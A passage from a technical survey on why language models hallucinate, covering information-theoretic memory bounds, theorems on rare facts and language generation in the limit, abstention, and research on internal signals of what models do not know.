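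Suppose the row has ten bits and there are two hash functions. Storing "cat" sets bits 2 and 7, and storing "dog" sets bits 7 and 9. The misspelling "cta" leads to bits 3 and 7, and the filter rejects it because bit 3 is still 0. But "dgo" leads to bit 2, which "cat" set, and bit 9, which "dog" set, so the filter accepts it even though nobody stored it. False readings in superposition arise in much the same way, when two features that are present make a third look present too.

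Extra hash functions give the filter more chances to catch a new word, but they also set more of the row's bits to 1. The best compromise leaves half the bits at 0. Each position checked then has a 50% chance of exposing a new word, so with seven hash functions the filter mistakes about one new word in 128 for a stored one. This takes about 10 bits of memory per stored word, however long the words are.

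### A minimum for every design

Carter and colleagues proved that a membership tester that wrongly accepts a fraction e of the items not stored needs at least log₂(1/e) bits per stored item, assuming the stored set is a tiny part of all possible items. At e = 1%, the minimum is 6.64 bits per stored item.

The proof works by counting the memory's possible states. Each state accepts about 1% of all items. A set of n items is compatible with a state only if all n fall within that 1%, which is true of about one set in 100ⁿ. Covering every possible set therefore takes at least 100ⁿ states, which require log₂(100ⁿ) = 6.64n bits. Halving the error rate e adds one bit per item, so an error rate of 0.1% takes 9.97 bits per item and one in a million takes 19.9.

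Real designs come close to this minimum. Several store a fingerprint of each item, a short hash that the tester compares with the fingerprint of whatever it is testing.

| Design | Does each item have its own slot? | Bits per item at e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | No | 9.6 |
| Table of fingerprints | Yes | 8.1 |
| Fingerprints spread over shared entries | No | 6.9 |
| Minimum for any design | | 6.64 |

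The table of fingerprints needs 1.44 bits per item above the minimum to store the function that assigns each item its slot. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, avoided most of this overhead by computing each fingerprint from several entries in an array, with each entry shared by many items. The figure of 6.9 bits is for four entries per item, and using more brings the total closer to the minimum.

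The Bloom filter and the shared array are distributed representations, but the table of fingerprints is not. All three are subject to the same minimum memory requirement, and the one that uses the least memory is distributed. The false positives therefore come from a shortage of memory, and giving each item its own record would not remove them unless the memory also grew. A database can reject every unknown name only because it uses enough memory to store each known name in full.

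### What recognition adds to the cost of a fact

A language model has to store a fact as well as recognize it. A birthday within a given century is one of about 36,525 dates, so storing it takes 15.2 bits. Recognizing that a person's birthday is in memory takes 6.64 bits at a 1% error rate, less than half as much.

*Bloom maps* (Talbot and Talbot, 2007) proves that a store that does both needs at least the sum of the two, which here is 21.8 bits per person. A store that only has to return the right birthdays for known people needs 15.2 bits per person. Computer scientists call this easier task retrieval, and a retrieval structure may return anything for an item outside its set. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh give the example of a program that tells girls' names from boys' names. It needs little more than one bit per name, but it will also classify a random string of letters as a girl's or a boy's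 name. Storing the answers this way takes the least memory, but it produces hallucinations for unknown items.

By these figures, a memory full of birthdays would have to hold about 30% fewer of them to reject 99% of strangers. For the names, where the content is only one bit, the reduction would be 87%. The less content each fact has, the larger the share of facts a full memory must give up, though a memory with spare room doesn't have to give up any.

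The theorem by Talbot and Talbot also shows why a 1% error rate on single claims is too high for answering questions. Suppose a store answers "When was this person born?" by testing every date in the century. With e = 1%, about 365 dates would pass the test even for a person not in the store, so the store would always return a date. To keep the chance that any date passes down to 1%, e has to be about 1 in 3.65 million, which takes 21.8 bits, the same total as before.

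### Why limited memory favors confident errors

The classical bound covers testers that never forget. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li extended it to testers that do forget, and to testers that return a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let P be the distribution of scores on stored facts and Q the distribution on other plausible claims, which they treat as false. They proved that when facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

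KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible scores x. The divergence is zero if facts and falsehoods receive the same scores, and it grows as their scores become easier to tell apart. For a given limit on errors, the minimum is the smallest divergence that any pair of distributions within that limit can have.

A tester that accepts 90% of facts and 1% of falsehoods, for example, needs

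0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99) = 5.84 − 0.33 = 5.51 bits per fact.

So forgetting a tenth of the facts saves 1.13 bits per fact. With little memory, a store has to accept more falsehoods or forget more facts. Guo and Li worked out which is better under log loss, a standard training measure equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the truth.

With 4 bits of memory per fact, the store can accept every fact along with 1/16 of falsehoods, or it can accept only 1% of falsehoods but reject roughly 27% of facts. In the table below, each group of claims that the store cannot tell apart gets the score that minimizes log loss. The loss is the average on facts plus the average on falsehoods, in natural logarithms.

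| Use of 4 bits per fact | Facts accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Score if accepted | Score if rejected | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember everything | 100% | 6.25% | 94% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Forget some facts | 73% | 1% | 99% | 22% | 0.71 |

Forgetting facts leads to high log loss because the forgotten facts become mixed with nearly all the falsehoods, and the store has to give the whole group the same score, 22%. That score is too low for the forgotten facts and too high for the falsehoods. A store that keeps every fact can give almost all falsehoods a score of zero, and its scores are badly wrong for only a few.

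Guo and Li proved that the first pattern is the only optimal one for any limited amount of memory. In this pattern, all facts get the same high score, a fraction q of falsehoods also gets that score, and the other falsehoods get zero. The minimum memory is log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so q depends on memory alone. Weighting errors on falsehoods more heavily lowers the shared score but doesn't reduce the number of falsehoods that receive it.

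No threshold on the score can then remove the false positives. In the example, a threshold above 94% rejects every fact, and a lower one accepts every falsehood with the same score. The store still does well on the usual measures. Its AUROC is 0.97, and it is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of facts and falsehoods, because 94% of the claims it accepts are facts.

This explains confident errors, which the lossy compression account doesn't, but the explanation depends on log loss. If accepting all the falsehoods were penalized ten times as heavily as forgetting all the facts, the second row of the table would be better, with a total penalty of 0.37 against 0.63. With limited memory, a network must either forget some facts or accept some falsehoods, and the training objective determines which. Once a network has learned the first pattern, though, a developer can't produce the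 second by moving a threshold, because the network has to learn to use its memory differently.

### Tests on small and pretrained networks

Guo and Li tested the prediction on transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 weights. They trained each one to give high scores to 15,145 random strings of 15 letters and low scores to all other strings. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% higher than the smallest that could produce the log losses they measured. Many other strings scored as high as the stored ones, most clearly when the stored strings' scores were tightly clustered. When the training gave the stored strings little weight, both sets of scores spread out more than the theory predicts.

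These networks had very little memory. With equal weight on facts and falsehoods, the calculated minimum was 1.61 bits per string, which corresponds to giving a third of all falsehoods the same score as facts. The pattern held when the stored strings made up 30% of all possible strings, far from the sparse case the theorem describes, but the divergence was then 40 to 45% above the minimum.

In the second experiment, Guo and Li froze the roughly 2 billion weights of Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, and trained an add-on of about 104,000 or 209,000 new weights to recognize 10,000 items. The items were random 13-digit identifiers in some runs and ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. Across 12 runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster, but the ISBN runs came no closer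 to the minimum than the random-identifier runs.

Both experiments support the predicted shape of the scores. They are weaker evidence about memory, because the divergence between scores is only a lower limit on how much information the weights contain. Guo and Li also trained the networks directly on labeled falsehoods, which ordinary pre-training on text doesn't provide. A language model may therefore be much further from the minimum than these networks were.

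### How far the bound reaches

The theorem is about random facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Recognizing known facts takes less memory when they follow patterns, and the facts a model doesn't know often follow patterns too. For example, a model could learn to decline every question about private phone numbers, a rule that would take a few bits in total rather than several bits per number. The bound applies only when the known and unknown claims look equally plausible.

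Guo and Li also assume a closed world, in which every claim outside the stored set counts as false. This assumption suits the question of reporting ignorance, because to report what it does not know, a model has to separate what it has learned from everything else, including truths it never encountered. The assumption also excludes errors due to limited data, so the theorem isolates the effect of memory.

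The third assumption is that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. As their number approaches infinity, so does the memory a store needs to reject all of them, unless it also rejects every fact. But the memory grows slowly, since each doubling in the number of plausible claims adds only about one bit per fact to what an exact tester needs. For the 15,145 random strings, perfect storage would take about 58 bits per string, even though there are more than 10²¹ possible strings. Error-free recognition is therefore impossible only in the infinite limit, and with a finite number of plausible claims it requires a finite amount of memory.

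Under these assumptions, the bound applies to every method that accepts or rejects claims using only the model's weights. An internal signal might be more accurate than the model's stated confidence, if the stated confidence uses only part of the information in the weights, but it cannot exceed the bound. An outside store of facts can exceed the bound because it adds memory.

### How much memory large models have

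In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the memory limit of real models by training them on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They found that the models could store 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when the precision of each weight was reduced to 8 bits. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can therefore store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

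Morris and colleagues measured how much networks can store by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how many bits it takes to encode the strings with and without the trained network, and counted the difference as memorized. As they added data, the total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The networks in this experiment had at most 20 million weights, so applying the figure to the largest models is an extrapolation.

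At 2 bits per weight, recognizing a billion facts with a 1% error rate takes at least 3.3 billion weights. That is nearly half the weights in a 7-billion-weight model, but less than 1% of the hundreds of billions in DeepSeek-V3. Even an error rate of one in a million would take only 10 billion weights. A shortage of total memory is therefore unlikely to be why DeepSeek-V3 generated three false birthdays for Adam Kalai.

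Storing the facts themselves may be a tighter constraint. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through the data. This figure depends on the amount of training, because Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model can hold also rises steeply with the number of passes.

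Guo and Li give a different reason to think that memory is scarce. They argue that only a small part of a model's memory is available for random facts such as birthdays. Common training methods discourage memorization, and grammar and other regularities take memory first because they help to predict far more text. If they are right, broad learning does compete with the detection of gaps. The add-on to Qwen stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits about the items per trainable weight, which shows how much the available memory can differ from the total.

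When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorized individual examples until their capacity ran out, and only then began to generalize. One theory is that a full memory forces a network to share information between examples. Morris and colleagues also used low loss on a text as a sign that it had been in the training data. For a network with 1.5 billion weights, this test scored 0.96 after training on 19 million examples and 0.55 after training on 171 million, where 0.5 is guessing. They predict that the test would fail for the average text in most modern models.

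This is good evidence that training on a lot of text erases the trace of any single passage. It is weaker evidence about facts, which can appear in many passages, and it covers only one kind of test. Recognition also lasted longer than recall, as it does in Hopfield networks. In some cases the test scored 0.97 even though the network could not reproduce any of the texts.

Guo and Li support their view that little memory is available for random facts by citing an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented personal profiles. A model with about 253 million weights reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in its training text. Models made up fluent false details about people who appeared fewer than a certain number of times. But at 2 bits per weight, the 253-million-weight model could store more than 1,000 bits per profile, far more than a few biographical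 details need. The training methods may have kept it from using that capacity, as Guo and Li suggest, or four appearances may have been too few to learn from.

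## Does learning widely from limited text force false answers?

A model with unlimited memory would still lack every fact that its training text leaves out. It could say nothing about those facts, but computer scientists have proved that, under certain conditions, any learner must produce some false statements. One group of theorems covers facts that appear rarely in the text, and another covers learners that try to produce every true statement of some kind. How far these theorems apply to a model's reports of what it does not know depends on their assumptions and on whether a learner can avoid false statements by abstaining.

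### Facts that the text mentions once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied a learner in ideal conditions. The learner can have any design and any amount of memory. Every training document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the world doesn't change. The facts are random, like birthdays. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday.

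A base model learns to predict text like this. The next post about lunch will probably describe a meal the model has never read about, so a model that predicts well must spread some probability over such meals. This helps a phone suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But when the same model generates text, it picks among those meals at random, and almost none of them took place.

The rate of these errors depends on what share of future text will state facts missing from the training text. Nobody can observe that share directly, but a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, estimates it as the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If we remove one training example at random, the chance that no other example states the same fact equals that fraction. The next new example will be as typical as the one we removed, so it has about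 the same chance of stating a fact missing from the training text.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 people's birthdays are mentioned only once. Then about 20% of future mentions will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. If a model matches the text, about 20% of its birthday statements will also be about such people, and nearly all of those will be wrong. These errors don't involve the 200 people mentioned once, because this ideal learner can remember all of their birthdays.

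Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text. The third term is tiny for lunches, because false combinations of person, food, place and date vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, however, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term is then 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound empty. If 90% certainty is enough, the term falls to about 0.08.

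The proof also assumes that every claim missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. This fails for people with fixed habits, since a model could learn that someone always eats the same lunch and be right about days it never read about. The proof further assumes that the missing claims are all equally likely to come up in future text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this second assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the ratio of missing claims to facts.

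These conditions limit the kinds of fact the theorem covers. It does not imply that a model will make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. It also gives little reason to expect invented references to published articles, since most real references appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may come from limited memory. For random facts, reading more text may not reduce these errors, because in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

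Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound cannot be much higher, by describing a nearly calibrated learner whose error rate is at most the once-seen share. The learner keeps a list of every fact it has read. To generate a statement, it picks a random claim that is not on the list with probability equal to the once-seen share, and otherwise picks a random entry from the list. Because it stores each fact separately, distributed storage cannot be the cause of its false statements.

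### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general bound by comparing text generation with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. In their test, half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors, drawn at random from all plausible errors. A base model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They proved that

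error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

A model can fail the test by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. If it accepts 10% of all possible errors, each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of what it generates. If the valid statements it rejects make up 20% of real text, and δ is zero, then statements it rejects must also make up 20% of its own output. Rejected valid statements can account for at most V/E of its total output, so the rest of that 20% must be errors.

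For example, imagine 1,000 people, 500 of them well known. Statements about the well-known people make up 80% of all birthday statements, and the model has learned all their birthdays. It has learned nothing about the other 500, so it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all their possible birthdays. There are 364,000 possible errors across all 1,000 people, so the cut-off is 1/364,000, or 0.00027%.

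| Type of statement | Share of real text | Model's probability for each statement | Accepted? | Share of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, known person | 80% | 0.16% | Yes | 80% |
| False, known person | 0% | 0% | No | 0% |
| True, unknown person | 20% | 0.00011% | No | 0.05% |
| False, unknown person | 0% | 0.00011% | No | 19.95% |

On the test, the model rejects 20% of the true statements and accepts no false ones, so its error rate is 10%. The lower bound on generated errors is therefore 2 × 10% − 1/364 − 0, or 19.7%, just below the actual rate of 19.95%.

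Kalai and colleagues then used the reduction to extend the earlier theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If the right answers are random and independent of each other, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. When 20% of the examples are birthdays seen once, and δ is zero, 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%. The rule that 20% seen once means at least about 20% errors therefore holds only for very large collections of text, which is what language models train on.

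The same reduction also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot correctly choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" when the deciding pronoun came earlier. On a test made of one such pair of sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, reliably counts one. If shared weights made it harder for a network to separate true statements from false ones, the resulting errors would be of this type. A better model could make fewer of them, though it still could not infer a random birthday missing from its training data.

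### Why abstention escapes the bound

In the theorems on rare facts, calibration means that a model generates a statement as often as that statement occurs in real text, which differs from what calibration means for a model's answers. The condition on δ is weaker than this, because it compares only two totals. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would satisfy it.

Pre-training tends to make δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce its training loss. A model whose loss can't be reduced by such rescaling has a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that any network flexible enough to make this adjustment will approach a δ of zero during training.

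Now suppose the model in the birthday example says "I don't know" whenever a question is about one of the 500 unknown people. It no longer makes any errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because δ has risen to 20%. Real text about these people gives dates, while the model abstains, so its answers about them no longer resemble the text and it predicts text less well. A random guess at a date is right once in 365 attempts, so by abstaining the model loses correct answers to only 0.05% of all questions.

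The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a model must give up knowledge to report its gaps. A model would lose more by reporting them if it had partial knowledge, because its guesses would often be right, or if it lacked the memory to recognize which people it has read about, but neither loss follows from the theorem. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they attribute those that remain after post-training to tests that reward guessing.

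Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the problem either. A base model would learn how often people give that answer to various questions. That frequency reflects what the writers didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model doesn't know.

The birthday model also has a perfect internal signal of whether it knows a person's birthday. It assigns 100% probability to one date if it knows the person, and 0.27% to every date if it doesn't. It produces false statements only because the generating step picks one of those equally likely dates and states it as fact. Kalai and Vempala likewise regard their theorem as consistent with findings that models carry information about when they are hallucinating. They point out that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

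### Generating valid statements forever

Broad knowledge is useful because learners can extend patterns to new cases, but random birthdays have no pattern to extend. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied this ability with a game between a learner and an opponent. Both know an infinite list of candidate languages. A language here is any infinite set of strings, and it can stand for all the statements that are true in one possible world. The opponent secretly chooses one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each example, the learner outputs a string that the opponent has not yet revealed, and it is never told whether that string belongs to the chosen language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs do.

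*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) illustrates the game with a collection of candidate languages whose strings are integers. One candidate contains all the integers, and each of the others contains every integer from some starting point upward, such as −2 or 5. After a single example, the learner can succeed forever by naming larger and larger numbers, because if 3 is valid, so is every integer above it, whichever candidate the opponent chose.

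Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some method succeeds in this game for every list of candidates. The result was surprising because an older version of the game, in which the learner has to name the language, is impossible to win for most interesting collections. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes it, their method keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before. Eventually the true language joins the chain permanently, and all later candidates are subsets of it, so outputs from far enough along the chain are valid. The drawback is that those later candidates may cover less and less of the language.

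In the integer game, the neglected part is the negative numbers. Suppose the lowest example so far is −2. The opponent may have chosen the integers from −2 upward, in which case −3 is false, or all the integers, in which case −3 is true. No finite set of examples rules out the second possibility, so the learner can never be sure that it has found the lowest number.

Charikar and Pabbaraju turned this into a proof that no learner can cover everything. At each point in the game, they consider the set of all numbers the learner would go on to produce if the examples stopped. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the language started at 0. At some point the learner's set must contain only finitely many numbers below 0, or the learner would fail if the language really did start there. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upward until the set contains only finitely many numbers below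 −1. It repeats this for −2, −3 and every lower number. This eventually reveals every integer, so the language was the set of all integers, yet the learner's set repeatedly left out infinitely many of them. The proof allows the learner finitely many mistakes and counts as covered every number the opponent has revealed or the learner has named, and it still holds if the learner chooses outputs at random.

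Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for every collection in which naming the language is impossible, no generator that produces text one token at a time, as language models do, can eventually be both valid and broad. A valid generator never outputs a false string, and a broad one can output every true string it has not yet seen. The result also holds when the examples are random draws instead of an opponent's choices. If a generator had both properties, one could name the language by comparing the generator's possible outputs with the candidates, contradicting the assumption that naming it is impossible.

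The size of the trade-off depends on the definition of breadth. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe a collection made up of the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. A learner cannot identify which of these sets is the true language, so the theorem applies. But a learner that lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on names every number in the language and makes at most one mistake.

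### Abstaining in the integer game

The rules require an output at every step, so the trade-off does not cover a learner that can say "I don't know". In the integer game, such a learner avoids all mistakes if it classes every number from the lowest example upward as true and every lower number as unknown. If the language starts at −2, then as soon as −2 appears, the learner accepts every true number and says "I don't know" to −3 and everything below it.

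A learner that abstains whenever it is uncertain gives up much more in another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples. Each language there consists of an infinite sequence with equal steps, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus any finite set of stray numbers. The examples seen so far could all be strays, so the learner can never be certain that a new number is valid. If it answers only when certain, it can only repeat what it has seen. It could instead add the gap between the two largest examples to the larger one. This always gives a valid number once all the strays have appeared and the two largest examples belong to the sequence, but the learner can never tell whether that has happened.

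Of the results in these theorems, this one best supports the view that generalization and self-knowledge conflict, because the learner extends the pattern correctly but cannot certify that it has. The conflict arises only if the learner must be certain even in the worst case. If it had reason to think that long runs of strays were unlikely, it could grow more confident as the pattern continued and report that confidence.

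### How much breadth validity costs

Kalai and colleagues summarize the work on breadth as showing that a model that generalizes must either produce invalid outputs or miss some valid ones. Missing some may be a minor fault, however, and later work has measured how much a generator must miss if it produces only valid outputs.

In 2025, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed that an eventually valid generator can always cover at least an eighth of the language, measured along a fixed ranking of its strings (described in Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025, *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*). Kleinberg and Wei's *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that the guarantee has since risen to one half for every collection, which is the best possible. The guarantee stops at half because the generator gets no credit for repeating an example and the opponent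 can reveal about half the strings before the generator reaches them, so the missing half doesn't measure ignorance. With nine outputs per example instead of one, the corresponding benchmark is 90%.

In the integer game, the learner can achieve this by taking a few risks. Each time a new lowest number appears, the learner names the number just below it. If the language starts at −2, new lowest numbers eventually stop appearing, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes. If the language contains all the integers, the learner names roughly every second negative number, even when the opponent reveals them one by one. At other steps, the learner can safely name the numbers above the lowest example.

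A generator can produce a large share of a language overall and still cover one topic poorly, so Kleinberg and Wei also measured coverage within every large region. For strings arranged along a line, the best guaranteed share ranges from zero to one half, depending on the collection of possible languages, and one generator can achieve the best share for every language in the collection. This is not always possible when strings have two or more coordinates, like the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. A generator that does as well as possible for one language may then have to do worse if another is the true one. Requiring valid output can therefore reduce breadth, but it often still allows a lot of it.

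These shares count everything a learner outputs while it continues to receive examples. A language model whose training has ended is more like a learner frozen at one moment. Mehrotra and colleagues report that for some collections no valid method can guarantee a positive share at every late stage, although one method comes arbitrarily close to full coverage again and again. They also prove that imperfect examples limit breadth more than validity. Valid generation remains possible for every collection if the fraction of false or missing examples shrinks to zero. But no method can guarantee a positive share for every collection if there are infinitely many bad examples, however rare, unless the examples arrive roughly in order from easy to hard.

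### What labeled falsehoods add

The trade-off between validity and breadth disappears if the learner also receives negative examples, meaning strings labeled as false. A single negative example can show that a candidate language is too large, which true examples can never do. In the integer game, learning that −3 is false and −2 is true is enough to identify the language. Kalavasis and colleagues note that with both kinds of example, a learner can achieve validity and breadth for every countable collection of languages. They see this as a theoretical reason for giving models feedback in post-training.

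Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a parallel result about detecting errors. Their detector receives true examples one at a time, can check whether the model would output any given string, and must decide whether the model ever outputs a false one. It can succeed for exactly those collections of languages in which a learner can identify the correct language from true examples, which excludes most interesting collections. Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives false examples and each example is labeled true or false.

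The integer game shows why true examples are not enough to detect hallucinations. Suppose a model can output any integer. It hallucinates if the language starts at 0 but not if the language contains all the integers. The opponent can reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector flags the model as hallucinating, then reveal −1 and continue upward until the detector flags the model again. If the opponent keeps repeating this with ever lower numbers, the language contains all the integers, so the model never hallucinates and the detector is wrong infinitely often.

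This detector has to establish whether the model's outputs are true, which is harder than establishing whether the examples support them. If the lowest example is −2, an output of −50 clearly has no support, even though it may be true. To report its ignorance, a model only needs to judge whether the examples support an output. The impossibility result is therefore a serious obstacle to automatic fact-checking, but it does not show that a model can't recognize gaps in its knowledge.

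Labeled falsehoods also help less with random facts than with patterns. In the game, the learner eventually sees a label for every string, but in a finite text, a list of wrong birthdays for other people doesn't help a model work out when an unmentioned person was born. Such labels could still teach the model to abstain on questions of that kind, provided that it can tell which people it has read about.

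None of these theorems depends on how the learner stores what it has learned. Kleinberg and Wei describe the impossibility results in their framework as "architecture-independent", and the bound on rare facts applies to a list of separate records as much as to a neural network. Limited text can therefore force a learner to make false statements if it has to imitate the text or produce every truth, but not if it may abstain. A learner that answers only when certain, however, may have to give up generalizing. Whether a trained language model can abstain when it should depends on how much its activations and output probabilities reveal about what it has learned.

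## Do language models carry internal signals of what they do not know?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model can learn to predict which questions it will get right. They had a base model with 52 billion weights answer many trivia questions 30 times each. They then added a small output to the network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of the 30 answers would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

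On new trivia questions, P(IK) distinguished questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86, and it was well calibrated. The researchers also tested P(IK) on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and story completion together.

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on four tasks |
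|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Math word problems (new in both cases) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) beat chance on every new task, though only slightly on some. Calibration carried over less well. The scores were mostly too low, and on story completion they were low for almost every question. The arithmetic result may partly reflect that sums with longer numbers are visibly harder.

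Another of their results is hard to explain by question difficulty. P(IK) was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" It rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had never trained P(IK) on questions with articles attached.

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole network along with the new output, so their experiment shows that a network can learn to predict what it does not know, but not that the base model already carried a usable signal. Other methods test for such a signal without changing the weights.

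### Agreement among repeated answers

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers disagree. As *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains, it applies Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to the meanings of a model's answers instead of their exact words. The researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

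H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all name Paris, some as "Paris" and some as "It's in Paris", they form one group and H is 0. If ten answers name four different cities, in groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, H is 1.85 bits. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday give 1.58 bits, the highest possible value for three answers.

Semantic entropy requires no access to activations, but generating all those answers takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that uses less compute by estimating the entropy from the model's activations. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, these estimates detected hallucinations better than classifiers trained directly on whether answers were right, though methods that used ten times as much compute did better.

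If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents errors that models make with high certainty even though they know the right answer. Small changes to the prompt, such as presenting the question as part of a child's school project, produced errors on facts the models knew.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests similar errors with questions about scientists. Llama-3.1-8B could state the relevant facts when asked for them separately, but often failed on questions that combined them. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.53. The best activation-based method reached 0.73 on questions where the model had shown it knew the facts, and 0.65 on the whole set. But these errors were failures to use knowledge, so there is no reason to expect a signal of missing knowledge to catch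 them.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, such as the probability that the model's answer will be right. A probe this simple can't look up a birthday or solve a problem by itself, so if it works, the activations must already contain the information in an easily extracted form.

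In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Probes trained on trivia also predicted which questions a model would answer correctly on other tests of knowledge, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score. This contradicts Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that the phrase has no internal correlate.

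Similar signals exist for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, before a model wrote any code, a probe could predict whether the code would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for predictions based on prompt length alone.

Activations recorded while a model answers can also help detect errors. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better than earlier methods by reading activations at the exact words that state the answer. But their probes worked on new tasks only if those tasks required similar skills, so they found no universal signal of truth.

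Cheang and colleagues conclude from their two classes of error that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether what it recalls is true. Distinguishing recall from guessing is still enough for a model to report what it does not know.

### How a model recognizes a name

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers have to change a signal to learn whether it affects the model's behavior.

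Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations down into a small number of directions, many of which correspond to recognizable properties. This partly undoes superposition, the packing of many features into few units.

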